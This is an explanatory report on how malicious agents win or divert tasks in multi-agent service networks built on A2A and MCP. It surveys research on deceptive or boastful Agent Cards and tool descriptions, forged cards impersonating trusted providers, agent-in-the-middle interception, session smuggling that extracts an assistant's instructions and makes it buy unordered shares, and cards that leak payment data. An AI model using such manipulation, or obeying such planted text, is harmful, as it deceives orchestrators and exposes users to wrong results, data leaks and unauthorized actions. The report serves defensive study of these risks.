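# When malicious agents divert users' tasks: effects on the reliability of multi-agent service networks

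## How AI agents find and hire other agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other software. Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to agents run by other companies or individuals, forming a multi-agent service network. One agent, the orchestrator (some papers call it a supervisor), takes a request from a user, looks for agents with the skills it needs, sends them tasks and assembles the results. The agents that take on those tasks are provider agents. Routing means deciding which agent receives which task.

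Orchestrators assign tasks to agents based largely on descriptions that the agents' own operators wrote. An operator can therefore win work for a weak or malicious agent by describing it favorably. The user may then get a worse result and never learn why, because they dealt only with the orchestrator.

### One request, from the user and back

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes a planning agent that has to review a contract. It splits up the job and searches a registry, a directory of agents, for one that can summarize the indemnification clauses, which set out when one party must cover the other's losses. It hires an agent that advertises this skill and adds the resulting summary to its review. The summary is wrong because the hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose without keeping track of which party indemnifies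 which. The planner sees no crash, delay or malformed reply that would reveal the error. Mittal calls such an answer confident-wrong, meaning that it is fluent, well-formed and incorrect, with no sign of doubt.

The example is invented, but each step has a counterpart in software that companies now use. The main protocol for agents that hire agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, trace a request through it and call the sequence the discovery-to-invocation process. For the contract review it would run as follows:

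1. The user gives the planner the contract, and the planner obtains the web addresses of one or more candidate providers.
2. The planner requests an Agent Card from each address. The card is a machine-readable file in which the provider describes itself.
3. The planner copies the free-text parts of the cards into its language model's context window, the text that the model reads before it responds.
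4. The model decides, on the basis of that text, whether to hire the provider.
5. The provider does the work and returns a result, and the planner delivers the finished review to the user.

No person reads the cards during this process. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues place the critical point at step 3, where text written by a stranger appears alongside the user's request and can influence the model's choice. By then, the provider has only published a file.

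A2A does not specify where the addresses in step 1 come from, but A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists the usual sources. A provider can publish its card at a fixed path on its own web domain, where any client that knows the domain can fetch it. It can also list the card in a registry that clients search by skill or keyword. Alternatively, a developer can write the provider's details directly into the orchestrator's settings. An agent may look for others before a task begins or during one, when it notices a need, according to IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft from the body that maintains internet standards.

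Once the planner has chosen an agent, the work becomes a task with a recorded state. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), lists four ways a task can end: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The provider's own software reports the state. An agent that identifies the indemnification task as beyond its abilities can reject it, and one that breaks down can report that it failed, but the agent in Mittal's example would mark its work as completed, just as a competent agent would.

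### What a provider's description contains

Version 1.0 of A2A, which its maintainers froze in March 2026, gives the Agent Card fourteen fields, eight of them required. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mark four as natural language for a model to read. These are the agent's name, its description, its list of skills and, optionally, the organization behind it. The list of skills matters most for routing. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and may include example requests. The official definition, reproduced in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept" covering behaviors the agent is likely to succeed at. Ghumare tells developers that the examples are closer to product copy than to documentation, since other agents read the skills when deciding whether to send work.

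Most of the remaining fields are for ordinary software. They give the agent's address, the transport formats it supports, the media types it accepts and returns, and the way to log in. The field named "capabilities" is easy to misread, because it covers technical features such as streaming, not whether the agent can do a task such as reading a contract. If an entry in these fields is false, the client finds out quickly because the call fails, but a false entry under skills causes no such failure.

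The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is similar to A2A, but it connects an agent to tools such as databases and search services rather than to other agents. In the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server sends the client a list of its tools, the language model picks one, and the client calls it. Each tool has a name, a written description and a schema, which formally states the inputs that the tool expects. An output schema is optional. We can learn something about how models choose agents from experiments on how they choose tools, because in both cases the model relies on text that the supplier wrote.

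MCP tools may also carry annotations, which are short hints about behavior, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When annotations were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it knows it cannot trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and require clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

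Set side by side, the two formats cover much the same ground and stop at the same place.

| What an orchestrator may want to know | A2A 1.0 Agent Card | MCP tool definition |
|---|---|---|
| What the service does | Name, description, skills (free text) | Name, title, description (free text) |
| Where to reach it | Ordered list of addresses and transport formats | The server that lists the tool |
| What goes in and what comes out | Media types | Input schema, optional output schema |
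| How often the result is correct | No field | No field |
| What evidence supports the claim | No field | No field |
| When the claim needs checking again | No field | No field |

The last three rows follow Mittal's comparison. A card either lists a skill or doesn't, so a careful provider and a careless one can publish the same card. The format has no field for recording that accuracy drops on long contracts, or that the operator swapped the model last week. An operator could write an accuracy figure into the description, but nothing in the format ties that figure to a test. The optional signature on a card verifies who published the text but not whether the text is true.

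Output schemas offer only limited protection against bad results. MCP recommends that clients check structured results against the schema, and its documentation gives the example of a weather tool that must return a temperature as a number. A client that runs this check will catch a reply with the temperature missing but will accept a temperature that is twenty degrees off.

### Three ways to arrange the hiring

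Who makes the routing decision, and from what list, differs between systems, and the experiments on misdirected tasks differ with it.

With a central orchestrator, one agent chooses every provider. The contract planner would send the indemnification clauses to one provider and the payment terms to another, and both would return their results to it. It knows which agents it hired and can compare or check their results before they reach the user. But because one language model makes every assignment from one set of descriptions, a style of card that sways the model could do so on every request.

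In open discovery, candidates come from a registry where any operator may list an agent. The orchestrator queries the registry and receives a shortlist, so an agent must first make the shortlist and then be chosen from it. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design modeled on the internet's domain name system. A central root keeps the catalog of trusted registries. The registries verify that an operator controls the identity it claims, such as a web domain, and publish its capability descriptions. Separate servers called resolvers copy those descriptions, search them on request, drop expired, revoked or untrusted entries, and return the candidates. The orchestrator then verifies the chosen agent's credentials and connects. Discovery took 25 milliseconds on average in tests of the prototype, so speed looks like a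 small obstacle. The design's authentication levels all concern identity, so they can establish that the summarizing agent belongs to a certain company, but not whether it can tell one party to a contract from the other.

In hop-by-hop delegation, each agent does part of the work and then chooses the next agent. Each handover is a hop. In Mittal's extension of the contract example, the planner asks agent A to extract the obligations, A passes the clause summaries to agent B, and B asks agent C to resolve the cross-references. The planner chose only A and may not know that B and C exist, because A2A treats every agent as opaque. Ghumare explains that the client sees a card, a task number and a series of states, but not the other agent's model, tools or internal plan. The user's result therefore depends on routing decisions that neither the user nor the planner made. Mittal's model sets no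 limit on the depth of such chains.

Real systems can mix these arrangements. A central orchestrator might find A through a registry, and A might then delegate further without telling anyone.

### Reliability, availability, and what goes wrong in between

Dependable computing is the design of systems on which people can justifiably rely. Engineers who study it distinguish several concepts that people treat as one in everyday speech. The standard definitions go back to 2004 work by Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues, which Mittal cites for its classes of fault.

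A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. In the running example, the user receives a review that names the wrong party as liable. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, here the false summary in the planner's draft. If the planner checks the summary against the contract and discards it, the error does not cause a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, here the hired model's inability to keep track of the parties.

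These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the summarizing agent alone, it failed when it returned its answer. In a larger system that includes the planner, the same failure is a component fault that causes an error in the planner's draft. The sequence repeats at each hop along a chain of agents.

Reliability is the continuity of correct service, usually expressed as a probability. Mittal defines the reliability of agent *i*, written *r<sub>i</sub>*, as the probability that its result is correct on a given class of tasks, and lets it vary with features of the input such as length or subject. If an agent summarizes 70 of every 100 indemnification sections correctly, its reliability on that class is 0.7. The caller can read the claim on the agent's card but never observes *r<sub>i</sub>*.

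Availability is readiness to provide correct service, but operators commonly measure it as the share of time, or of requests, in which a system responds. An agent that answers the planner at any hour scores close to 100 percent on that measure, even if 30 of its 100 summaries are wrong. Uptime figures are therefore poor protection against a badly chosen provider. They reflect crashes and missed deadlines, which the planner can handle with a timeout and a second attempt, but not wrong answers that an agent presents confidently.

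### How far companies use this in 2026

The figures on A2A adoption come mostly from the standard's backers. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that the standard had more than 150 supporting organizations and was in production use in several industries. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), which announced the protocol's move to that foundation in August, names some of the users. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's built-in assistant, and the agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other Android phone makers so that users can start messages and calls through them. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS all support A2A agents.

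Support for a standard is a weak measure of its use, and the foundation's announcement gives no count of tasks that pass between companies. The WeChat connection also requires authorization from two sides, so it differs from an orchestrator hiring an unknown agent from a registry. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year. These downloads suggest heavy use of tools but are little evidence of delegation between agents of different firms.

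The best independent evidence on open discovery points to a small market so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards. Their search could not count agents behind a login or in a company's private catalog, so the count may greatly understate delegation inside firms and between established partners.

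## What counts as a diverted task

In Mittal's contract example, the planner hires an agent that cannot do the work. This counts as a diversion only if the registry listed a better agent that was available and the hired agent or its operator used deception to get the job. If the operator sincerely believed that its agent could follow indemnification clauses, the hiring was an honest mistake, not a diversion.

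A misroute occurs when a task reaches an agent less suited to it than an available alternative, whatever the cause. A diversion occurs when an agent that receives a task, or that agent's operator, uses deception to cause a misroute or an unneeded detour. The diversion rate, *d*, is the share of tasks that are diverted.

Published work uses other names for some kinds of task diversion. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) lists "task hijacking" among the results of forged Agent Cards. Mittal uses "misroute" only for a task that reaches an agent whose advertised skill does not match the real need. By this definition, a task sent to the weak summarizer is not misrouted, because the summarizer's card advertised the right skill.

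### A better agent, or no need for a detour

The most useful measure of an agent's suitability is its reliability on the class of tasks in question. Suppose the hired summarizer gets 70 of 100 indemnification sections right, and another agent in the registry gets 90 right at a similar price. If deception sends all 100 sections to the weaker agent, all 100 are diversions, including the 70 that come out well. The user gets 30 failures instead of 10, so the diversion causes 20 additional failures. If both agents were equally reliable and deception only determined which one was chosen, there was no diversion because the user lost nothing, even though the rival's operator lost business unfairly.

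The comparison holds only for one class of tasks, since the best agent for summarizing short contracts may be a poor choice for long ones. It also depends on the user's terms, so an accurate summarizer that passes the contract to a competitor is unsuitable for a confidential job.

An alternative is available if the orchestrator could have reached it, paid for it and lawfully sent it the data. The orchestrator itself can be the alternative. Mittal's planner, for example, runs on a capable model and could have summarized the clauses itself, so hiring a bad summarizer can be a misroute even when the registry lists no other.

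Some experiments do not establish that a better agent was available. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave language models 106 flight-booking requests and a choice between a ticketing agent's card and a reworded copy of it. They counted how often the models chose each card but did not check whether the copy's agent was worse at booking flights. Their result shows how much wording can sway a choice, which is only one part of diversion.

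A task can also be diverted when the right agent does the work. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a system with one orchestrator and nine specialized agents. To decide which agents each of 188 tasks needed, they ran the task without an attack, noted which agents took part, and reviewed the list by hand. Sending a friend a greeting, for example, needs only the messaging agent, so any involvement of the payment agent is a diversion. They call it an influential show-up when the orchestrator gives the task to the malicious agent, which passes it to the right specialist, collects the result and reports back.

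Diverted tasks often still succeed. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the orchestrator, a malicious agent that relied on its own messages got into 58 percent of the tasks outside its scope, while the task success rate fell by only 3 percentage points. These tasks count as diverted because an agent they did not need could read the user's data or alter the result. Successful diversions also came with an average of 4.43 extra tool calls per task, compared with 0.58 for failed attempts.

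Zhang and colleagues also count cases in which the malicious agent only advises the orchestrator on who should do the work. This report does not count those tasks as diverted, because the malicious agent never receives them. The two counts can differ greatly. When Kimi K3 played every role and the attacker enlisted other agents, the malicious agent took part in 58 percent of out-of-scope tasks but took over only 31 percent.

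### Deception that changes the route

In the simplest deception, an agent makes a false statement. For example, its card may list a skill it lacks or present it as another company's agent. An agent can also mislead others about its rivals. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes malicious agents that exaggerate their own performance and lead a monitor to underrate other agents' contributions.

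A description can mislead without containing anything false. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed only the description of one agent in a system with a central planner. By their account, the altered descriptions say nothing false about the agent, but they contain text that influences how the planner divides the job, which agent gets each part, or what each part requires. In the worst case, the share of tasks that succeeded fell from 84 to 37 percent. The definition of deception therefore has to include text that an operator passes off as a description to steer the planner.

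The line between ordinary advertising and deception is hard to draw. Yu and colleagues had a language model examine 32,000 descriptions from three public agent marketplaces. At least 23 percent contained material unrelated to the agent's function, inputs, outputs or conditions of use, ranging from claims of unlimited ability to remarks addressed to a planner. Operators write most such descriptions for people browsing a catalog, so it would be wrong to call a quarter of the market deceptive.

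Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people label the 310 public Agent Cards from their survey of the web. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The labelers initially agreed on 300 cards, and the other ten disagreements were all over whether a card was benign or suspicious. They judged only the text of the cards, so an agent whose card was labeled benign may still be unable to do what the card claims.

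A task counts as diverted only if the deception also changed where it went, compared with where it would have gone without the deceptive act. If a truthful card would have sent the indemnification clauses to the better summarizer, the false card diverted them. The false card made no difference if the planner ignores skills and always hires the cheapest agent.

Finally, the task must reach the deceiver's agent at some point. Yu and colleagues found that a single agent's description could distort the whole plan even when the planner gave that agent nothing to do. If a subtask goes to the wrong honest agent as a result, it is a misroute through outside sabotage, not a diversion. The attacker's agent receives no work, so an analyst looking for agents with suspiciously heavy traffic would not find it. An intruder who takes over a legitimate provider's agent and replaces its card does count as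 a deceiver, because whoever controls the agent is in effect its operator.

A malicious agent can divert a task without keeping it. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) describes a malicious agent that hands every task it receives to the least capable peer. That peer may be honest and describe itself accurately, but the task still counts as diverted because the malicious agent passed it on in bad faith. In another attack the paper describes, the malicious agent edits the task to appoint itself coordinator, so that all later work has to come back through it. Both attacks aim to waste time and money, and an attacker may prefer to leave the final answer correct so that nobody looks for a cause.

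### Attacks that leave the route alone

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., Findings of the ACL, July 2025) describes an Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which the attacker intercepts messages sent to one victim agent. An adversarial language model reads the messages, judges how well its earlier instructions worked, and writes new instructions for the victim. Every agent keeps its role and abilities, and the victim may be the right agent for its part of the task.

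The agents in these tests ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The attacker tried either to make the system refuse every request or to force a particular output, such as a wrong answer letter on a multiple-choice question or an extra function in a program. The attack succeeded more than 40 percent of the time in every combination of task, software framework and arrangement of agents, and more than 70 percent of the time in most. On biology questions in one framework, the attacker forced the wrong letter 93 percent of the time in a chain of three agents but 41 percent of the time in a tree, where agents on the same branch confer before they report upward.

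Interception and diversion require different protections. A2A uses HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that secures ordinary websites, to prevent eavesdroppers on the network from reading messages. This encryption does not help an orchestrator that has opened a secure connection to a malicious agent.

An attack can also redirect data without diverting the task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a malicious card that leads the orchestrator's model to send a user's private data to an outside address during an otherwise legitimate delegation.

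A properly chosen agent can abuse its position once work has begun. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks call one such technique agent session smuggling. In one demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for a briefing on AI market news, and the assistant delegated the job to a research agent. That agent asked a series of seemingly harmless questions, and the assistant's answers revealed its instructions, list of tools and earlier conversation with the user. In another, the research agent got the assistant to buy ten shares the user had not ordered. Both times the research agent also delivered the news summary, which is all the user would see in a normal chat window. The researchers had not observed the technique in real use.

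This case of session smuggling is not a diversion, because the deception came after the assignment and the same agent would have received the same task without it. One could still argue that a malicious agent is never the right choice, which would make every case of session smuggling a diversion. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate account of the research agent's skills would not have protected the user. Palo Alto Networks recommends that users confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel, which works whichever agent the orchestrator chose. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates trust in an agent's identity and declared abilities, which a client needs before any interaction, from the question of whether the agent then stays within its permissions.

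### Honest mistakes and borderline cases

Language models are poor judges of their own competence, and an operator may believe what its agent claims. Mittal describes such overclaims as faithful reports of mistaken beliefs. A task won through such a claim is an honest misroute. In his formal model, however, providers can choose their claims strategically to win work, which is much closer to deception. An operator that never tested its agent is between these two cases, and it seems reasonable to call its claim deceptive only if the operator knew it had no grounds for making it.

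An orchestrator may assign work to a weak agent whose description is accurate, perhaps because it misread the agent's card or because a keyword search ranked the agent first. This is a misroute but not a diversion, and it has to be fixed in the orchestrator or the registry.

An operator may earn trust with a strong model and then substitute a cheaper one. Tasks sent before the swap went to the right agent. Later tasks are diversions if another agent had become the better choice and the operator knew that accuracy had dropped but kept quiet to keep the work. If the operator's own supplier updated the model and nobody noticed the drop, the same tasks are honest misroutes. An Agent Card does not record such a swap, so an operator can make it without writing anything untrue. Mittal proposes a description that would state the model version and an expiry date, so keeping the old entry after a swap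 would be a false statement.

Registries might also sell their top positions. Zhang and colleagues point out that big brands with agents inside phone apps have a commercial interest in taking part in more of their users' tasks, so there could well be demand for these positions. If the registry marks paid entries and the orchestrator picks one anyway, any resulting misroute is honest. If the registry leaves them unmarked, it presents a purchased position as a judgment of quality. It makes sense to count that as a diversion when the provider knew the registry would hide the payment and a better agent lost the task because the payment was hidden. If only the registry knew, the provider deceived nobody, and the case resembles outside sabotage.

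### Seven faults, and which of them the caller can see

Mittal lists seven kinds of fault in networks of agents. The table applies them to the contract review.

| Fault | What happens | What the planner can see |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The summarizer does not respond | The missing reply |
| Timeout or omission | The summarizer is too slow or drops the request | The missed deadline |
| Refusal | The summarizer declines the job | The refusal, if the agent reports it |
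| Partial result | The summarizer covers only some of the clauses | The gap, if the agent reports it |
| Confident-wrong | A fluent summary names the wrong party | Nothing, without an independent check |
| Drift | Accuracy falls after a model update, and the card stays the same | Nothing |
| Misroute (Mittal's narrow sense) | The clauses go to an agent that advertises a different skill | Nothing in the protocol |

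A diverted task can end in any of these faults, or in a correct result. A malicious agent that crashed or timed out would soon stop receiving tasks, but a confident-wrong answer lets it keep receiving them. To detect such an answer, the planner has to test the agent beforehand on a task with a known answer, ask another model to judge the result, or check the result against a condition that a correct answer must meet.

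### Whether intent should count

The definition should leave out intent because the user's loss doesn't depend on it. A review that names the wrong party does the same damage whether the summarizer's operator lied or was mistaken. Intent is also hard to observe, whereas a test with known answers can expose a weak agent whatever the motives behind it. Prompt injection, in which text that a model reads overrides its proper instructions, can also be deliberate or accidental. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, find that an attacker can cause it on purpose and a user can cause it through unclear wording, and that both can lead to harmful behavior.

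Malice changes how much a defense reduces losses, because an adversary may study the planner's tests to get around them, unlike an operator who makes an honest mistake. Chhabra and colleagues cite experiments in which adaptive attackers got past eight defenses against injected instructions half the time. An adversary can also keep trying. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a malicious agent got into an out-of-scope task about half the time on a single attempt, and repeated attempts raised its chance of succeeding at least once to nearly 90 percent. Laws and colleagues expect a sophisticated attacker to hide by keeping its running times and handovers within the normal range and having an honest agent deliver the wrong answer.

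Mittal notes that agents with similar training data tend to fail on the same inputs in the same way, so three summarizers could all pick the wrong party through honest error, and a majority vote would not help. But honest errors do not change in response to the defense, so if the models and the mix of tasks stay the same, last month's rate of honest misroutes is a fair forecast for next month. A diversion rate measured against one fixed defense may be out of date as soon as attackers learn how that defense works.

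The definition of diversion should therefore include intent, provided that someone also counts the misroutes that involve no deception. The total misroute rate measures how often users get a worse agent than they could have had, while *d* measures only the losses that an adversary can increase on purpose. Researchers can measure *d* in the laboratory because they write the deceptive descriptions themselves. A live network's logs record which agent received a task, and perhaps which others were free, but not what the provider believed about its own agent.

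## How malicious agents win tasks they should not get

Because Agent Cards contain no evidence, an orchestrator's model can only estimate an agent's reliability from what the agent's own operator wrote. An operator can therefore win tasks with almost no effort by wording the card to raise that estimate, without making the agent more reliable.

Malicious agents can win tasks more easily because language models respond to details that have nothing to do with quality. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered two models pairs of identical tools with identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second. No attack was involved, and because the tools were identical, an irrelevant detail had to decide the choice. To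 exploit this, an attacker only needs to find out which irrelevant details affect a model's choice.

Choosing agents with a language model is nonetheless the dominant approach, according to *Towards Generalized Routing* (2025), which describes it as far more accurate than keyword rules or trained classifiers but still unreliable when there are many agents to choose from.

A malicious operator has three ways to influence which agent the orchestrator chooses. It can give a biased or false description of its own agent, pass the agent off as a provider the orchestrator already trusts, or get the agent admitted for a legitimate job and then persuade the orchestrator to send it other work. Most experiments concern self-description, although some of the highest diversion rates come from agents that were already inside the system.

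### Biased and false descriptions

In their flight-booking test, Qiao and colleagues changed the wording of one field of the ticketing agent's card at a time to isolate the effect of each change. They gave the 106 requests to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro.

| Difference between the two cards | Card the models preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| One name three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
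| One description repeated three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description positive, the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| Two descriptions closer in tone | More positive description | 84% |

Repeating a description adds no information, so the 89.6 percent figure cannot reflect better knowledge of the agent. The remaining choices in that trial all went to the orchestrator agent, so the card with the plain description was never chosen. The 98 percent figure is less useful as a forecast because few honest operators would describe their own agent negatively. The 84 percent figure is closer to what an attacker could expect against an ordinary competitor.

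Both models are now old. The published method also does not mention swapping the order of the cards, and Faghih and colleagues' result suggests that order alone can decide which card is chosen. The test is therefore good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence of how much.

*Agent In the Middle*, a proof of concept from the security vendor LevelBlue, gives a single example of an unsuitable agent winning a task. A LevelBlue consultant set up four dummy agents and asked the orchestrator to convert one pound into dollars. One agent was a currency converter, and another had a card stating that it could do everything and should have priority. The orchestrator's model identified the converter as the directly relevant agent in its written reasoning, but then picked the one advertised as able to do everything.

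The demonstration used only one question, and the consultant had hard-coded the agents' replies, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. It still illustrates a risk to companies. An intruder who has broken into one minor agent sees only the tasks meant for that agent, but may be able to attract the tasks meant for all the others by rewriting the agent's card.

Keysight's demonstration of an agent card that leaks the user's data is also a vendor's proof of concept. In its simulated hotel booking, the orchestrator collected and stored the cards of all remote agents before any user made a request, and the traveler's payment details leaked before the orchestrator delegated the task. Keysight published the work to announce matching tests in its own security product and reports no success rate. The example doesn't help estimate how often tasks are diverted, but it shows that an agent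 card can affect a task before the orchestrator delegates it.

A card can also mislead by omission. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is a security benchmark built around A2A's official sample code, with versions for travel, healthcare and finance. In one of its six attacks, called capability cloaking, an agent publishes an unremarkable card while its software does something the card leaves out. The researchers placed one such agent in each system. The attack had a 100 percent success rate, meaning that no system detected the agent in any trial, even though it was instructed to return obviously fabricated output. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by 17 to 28 points. Because the researchers put the agent in place themselves, the test does not measure how often such a card would win a task from an honest competitor.

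### What experiments on tools add

Researchers have studied how systems choose tools much more thoroughly than how they choose agents. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolHijacker, a method for generating the name and description of a malicious tool. It targets systems that choose a tool in two steps. First, a retriever compares the request with every tool description and returns the closest matches. Then a language model picks one of them.

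The attacker in these tests could not see the tool library, the retriever, the model or the users' exact requests, so it refined the malicious tool's description on a substitute system of its own. On MetaTool, a benchmark for tool selection, the malicious tool made the shortlist every time. It was selected 96.43 percent of the time when the substitute used Llama-3.3-70B and the real target used GPT-4o. Open agent discovery also shortlists candidates and then selects one, so an operator should not expect much protection from keeping its model or catalog secret.

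ToolHijacker puts instructions to the model in a tool's description. Faghih and colleagues obtained large effects with text closer to advertising. They compared tools with edited descriptions against identical tools with the original descriptions, listing each pair in both orders to cancel out the advantage of coming first. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both used a tool more than seven times as often as the original when its description made unsupported claims of superiority. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven.

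The two models responded differently to the same claims. Claiming that a tool is actively maintained made GPT-4.1 prefer it by 4.3 to 1 and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.8 to 1. Mentioning a famous company or person raised usage by 9 to 44 percent with GPT-4.1 but by at most 6 percent with Qwen. An attacker can tailor the tool's description to the orchestrator's model if they know which one it is, or combine several appeals if they don't.

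The advantage also depends on what competitors write. When one tool carried the strongest single kind of claim and the other carried the combined edits, usage across ten models averaged 37 percent for the first and 38 percent for the second. So honest operators have a reason to exaggerate too, if only to keep their share. Once they all do, the orchestrator can learn even less from the descriptions about which agent is good.

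Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, tested larger groups of competing tools. For each of ten jobs, such as weather forecasts or email validation, they took five real tools that could do it, so each started with about a fifth of the requests. The attacker revised one tool's name and description over ten rounds, using statistics on how often the model chose it. That tool's average share rose to 34 percent with Llama 3.1, 82 percent with DeepSeek, and between 46 and 74 percent with the other four models.

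These figures come from the best round for each tool, so they slightly overstate how well the method works. The comparison condition is perhaps more worrying, because it shows that getting a model to choose a tool takes little skill. Sneh and colleagues added the same boastful passage to each tool's original description, and this beat the ten-round procedure on five of the six models. With Grok 3 Mini, it won almost 90 percent of requests.

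The most recent results do not suggest that the problem is going away. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) report in *Spoofing the Toolbox* that malicious tools won 83 percent of the time on average and up to 92 percent with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

The mechanism works almost the same way for agents. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) describes how the standard selector in AutoGen, a widely used framework for multi-agent systems, gives a language model the names and descriptions of all available agents and asks it for one name. The model's task is the same as when it picks a tool. Yu and colleagues found that one agent's description can distort a planner's whole division of labor, which suggests that descriptions may matter even more when the model has to plan as well as choose.

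The percentages are harder to apply to networks where agents differ in skill. In the contests run by Faghih and Sneh and their colleagues, the competing tools were equally good, so the attacker's wins did not divert tasks from better tools. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used at least one tool correctly in close to 80 percent of requests, whatever the descriptions claimed. The attackers' win rates in both studies measure captured market share, and a model might choose a tool with a boastful description less often if the candidates' skills visibly differed.

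The attack in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) works only if the user's agent already has the malicious skill installed and the user reuses a prompt that the attacker published. An orchestrator that searches an open registry doesn't require agents to be installed first, so a stranger's agent can compete for a task on the day its card appears.

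*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that one false description in a shared registry can influence every agent that reads it, while a description stored inside one agent affects only that agent. Shared ratings carry the same risk. If orchestrators prefer tools with short response times, an operator can win tasks from all of them by manipulating that figure.

### Passing as a trusted provider

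An attacker can win tasks without competing on quality by impersonating an agent that already wins them. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) lists forged Agent Cards and forged replies to discovery requests among the threats to A2A. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also describe an attacker breaking into a legitimate provider's domain and replacing its Agent Card. They consider this more serious than a card on a newly registered domain, because the attacker inherits any approval the provider had earned, including a place on a list of vetted agents.

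The main measurement comes from A2ASecBench, in which Li and colleagues showed a model one genuine card among ten near-copies. They counted the attack as successful if the model failed to identify the genuine card. The average success rate across five models was 82 percent in both travel and healthcare and 83 percent in finance.

These rates are high, but slightly lower than guessing would produce. A model that chooses blindly among *k* fakes and one genuine card picks a fake with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 91 percent with ten fakes. Li and colleagues also varied the number of fakes in a separate test.

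| Fakes beside one genuine card | Blind guess picks a fake | Measured success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 76% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% |
| 7 | 88% | 95% |
| 10 (main test) | 91% | 82–83% |

In the separate test, the result was close to chance with three fakes and somewhat above it with seven. In another ranking test with ten fakes, a fake came first 99 percent of the time. The models may have been slightly biased toward some of the altered cards, but the number of fakes explains most of the pattern. The experiment shows that models can barely distinguish a genuine card from a close copy, not that the copies are especially persuasive. An attacker who can list many copies in a registry could win most of the tasks just by outnumbering the original.

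However, a wrong choice in this test would often have been harmless. Li and colleagues list nine kinds of alteration, and only one changes the agent's address. A planner that picked any of the other fakes would still have sent its task to the genuine agent. The 82 percent therefore measures how often planners failed to recognize the genuine card, and the rate of diverted tasks could be far lower. A real impersonator would change the address, which gives the orchestrator at least one detail to check against an outside record.

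### Persuading the orchestrator from inside

An agent that already has a legitimate job can ask for more work in its messages to the orchestrator. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this succeeds in SUA-Arena, the simulated system of one orchestrator and nine specialized agents that they also used for their show-up results. They took 155 of its 188 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote the other 33 themselves.

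Each session began with a task that belonged to the malicious agent, such as a delivery for a delivery agent. The agent sent its attack messages during this task. Two to four tasks meant for other agents followed. The malicious agent made no further attacks during these tasks, but the orchestrator kept its memory of what had happened. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the malicious agent had become involved in the later tasks. They ran 30 sessions for each of six attack strategies and repeated the procedure three times.

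The table shows results for six orchestrator models when the attacker always ran on Qwen3.8-Flash and relied only on its own messages. Zhang and colleagues call these non-peer attacks.

| Orchestrator | Malicious agent got involved | Malicious agent took over the task | Fall in task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73% | 70% | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 61% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58% | 57% | 3 |
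| Kimi K3 | 56% | 54% | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39% | 36% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32% | 31% | 2 |

Cases in which the agent only gave advice are not diversions, so the middle column gives the diversion rate, which is between 31 and 70 percent. These numbers are easier to interpret than those from the tool experiments because none of these tasks needed the malicious agent.

For most of the models, the attack barely changed the task success rate. With GLM-5.3, the malicious agent took over three tasks in five, but the success rate dropped by only 2 points. A company that judged its orchestrator by completed tasks would probably not notice the attack.

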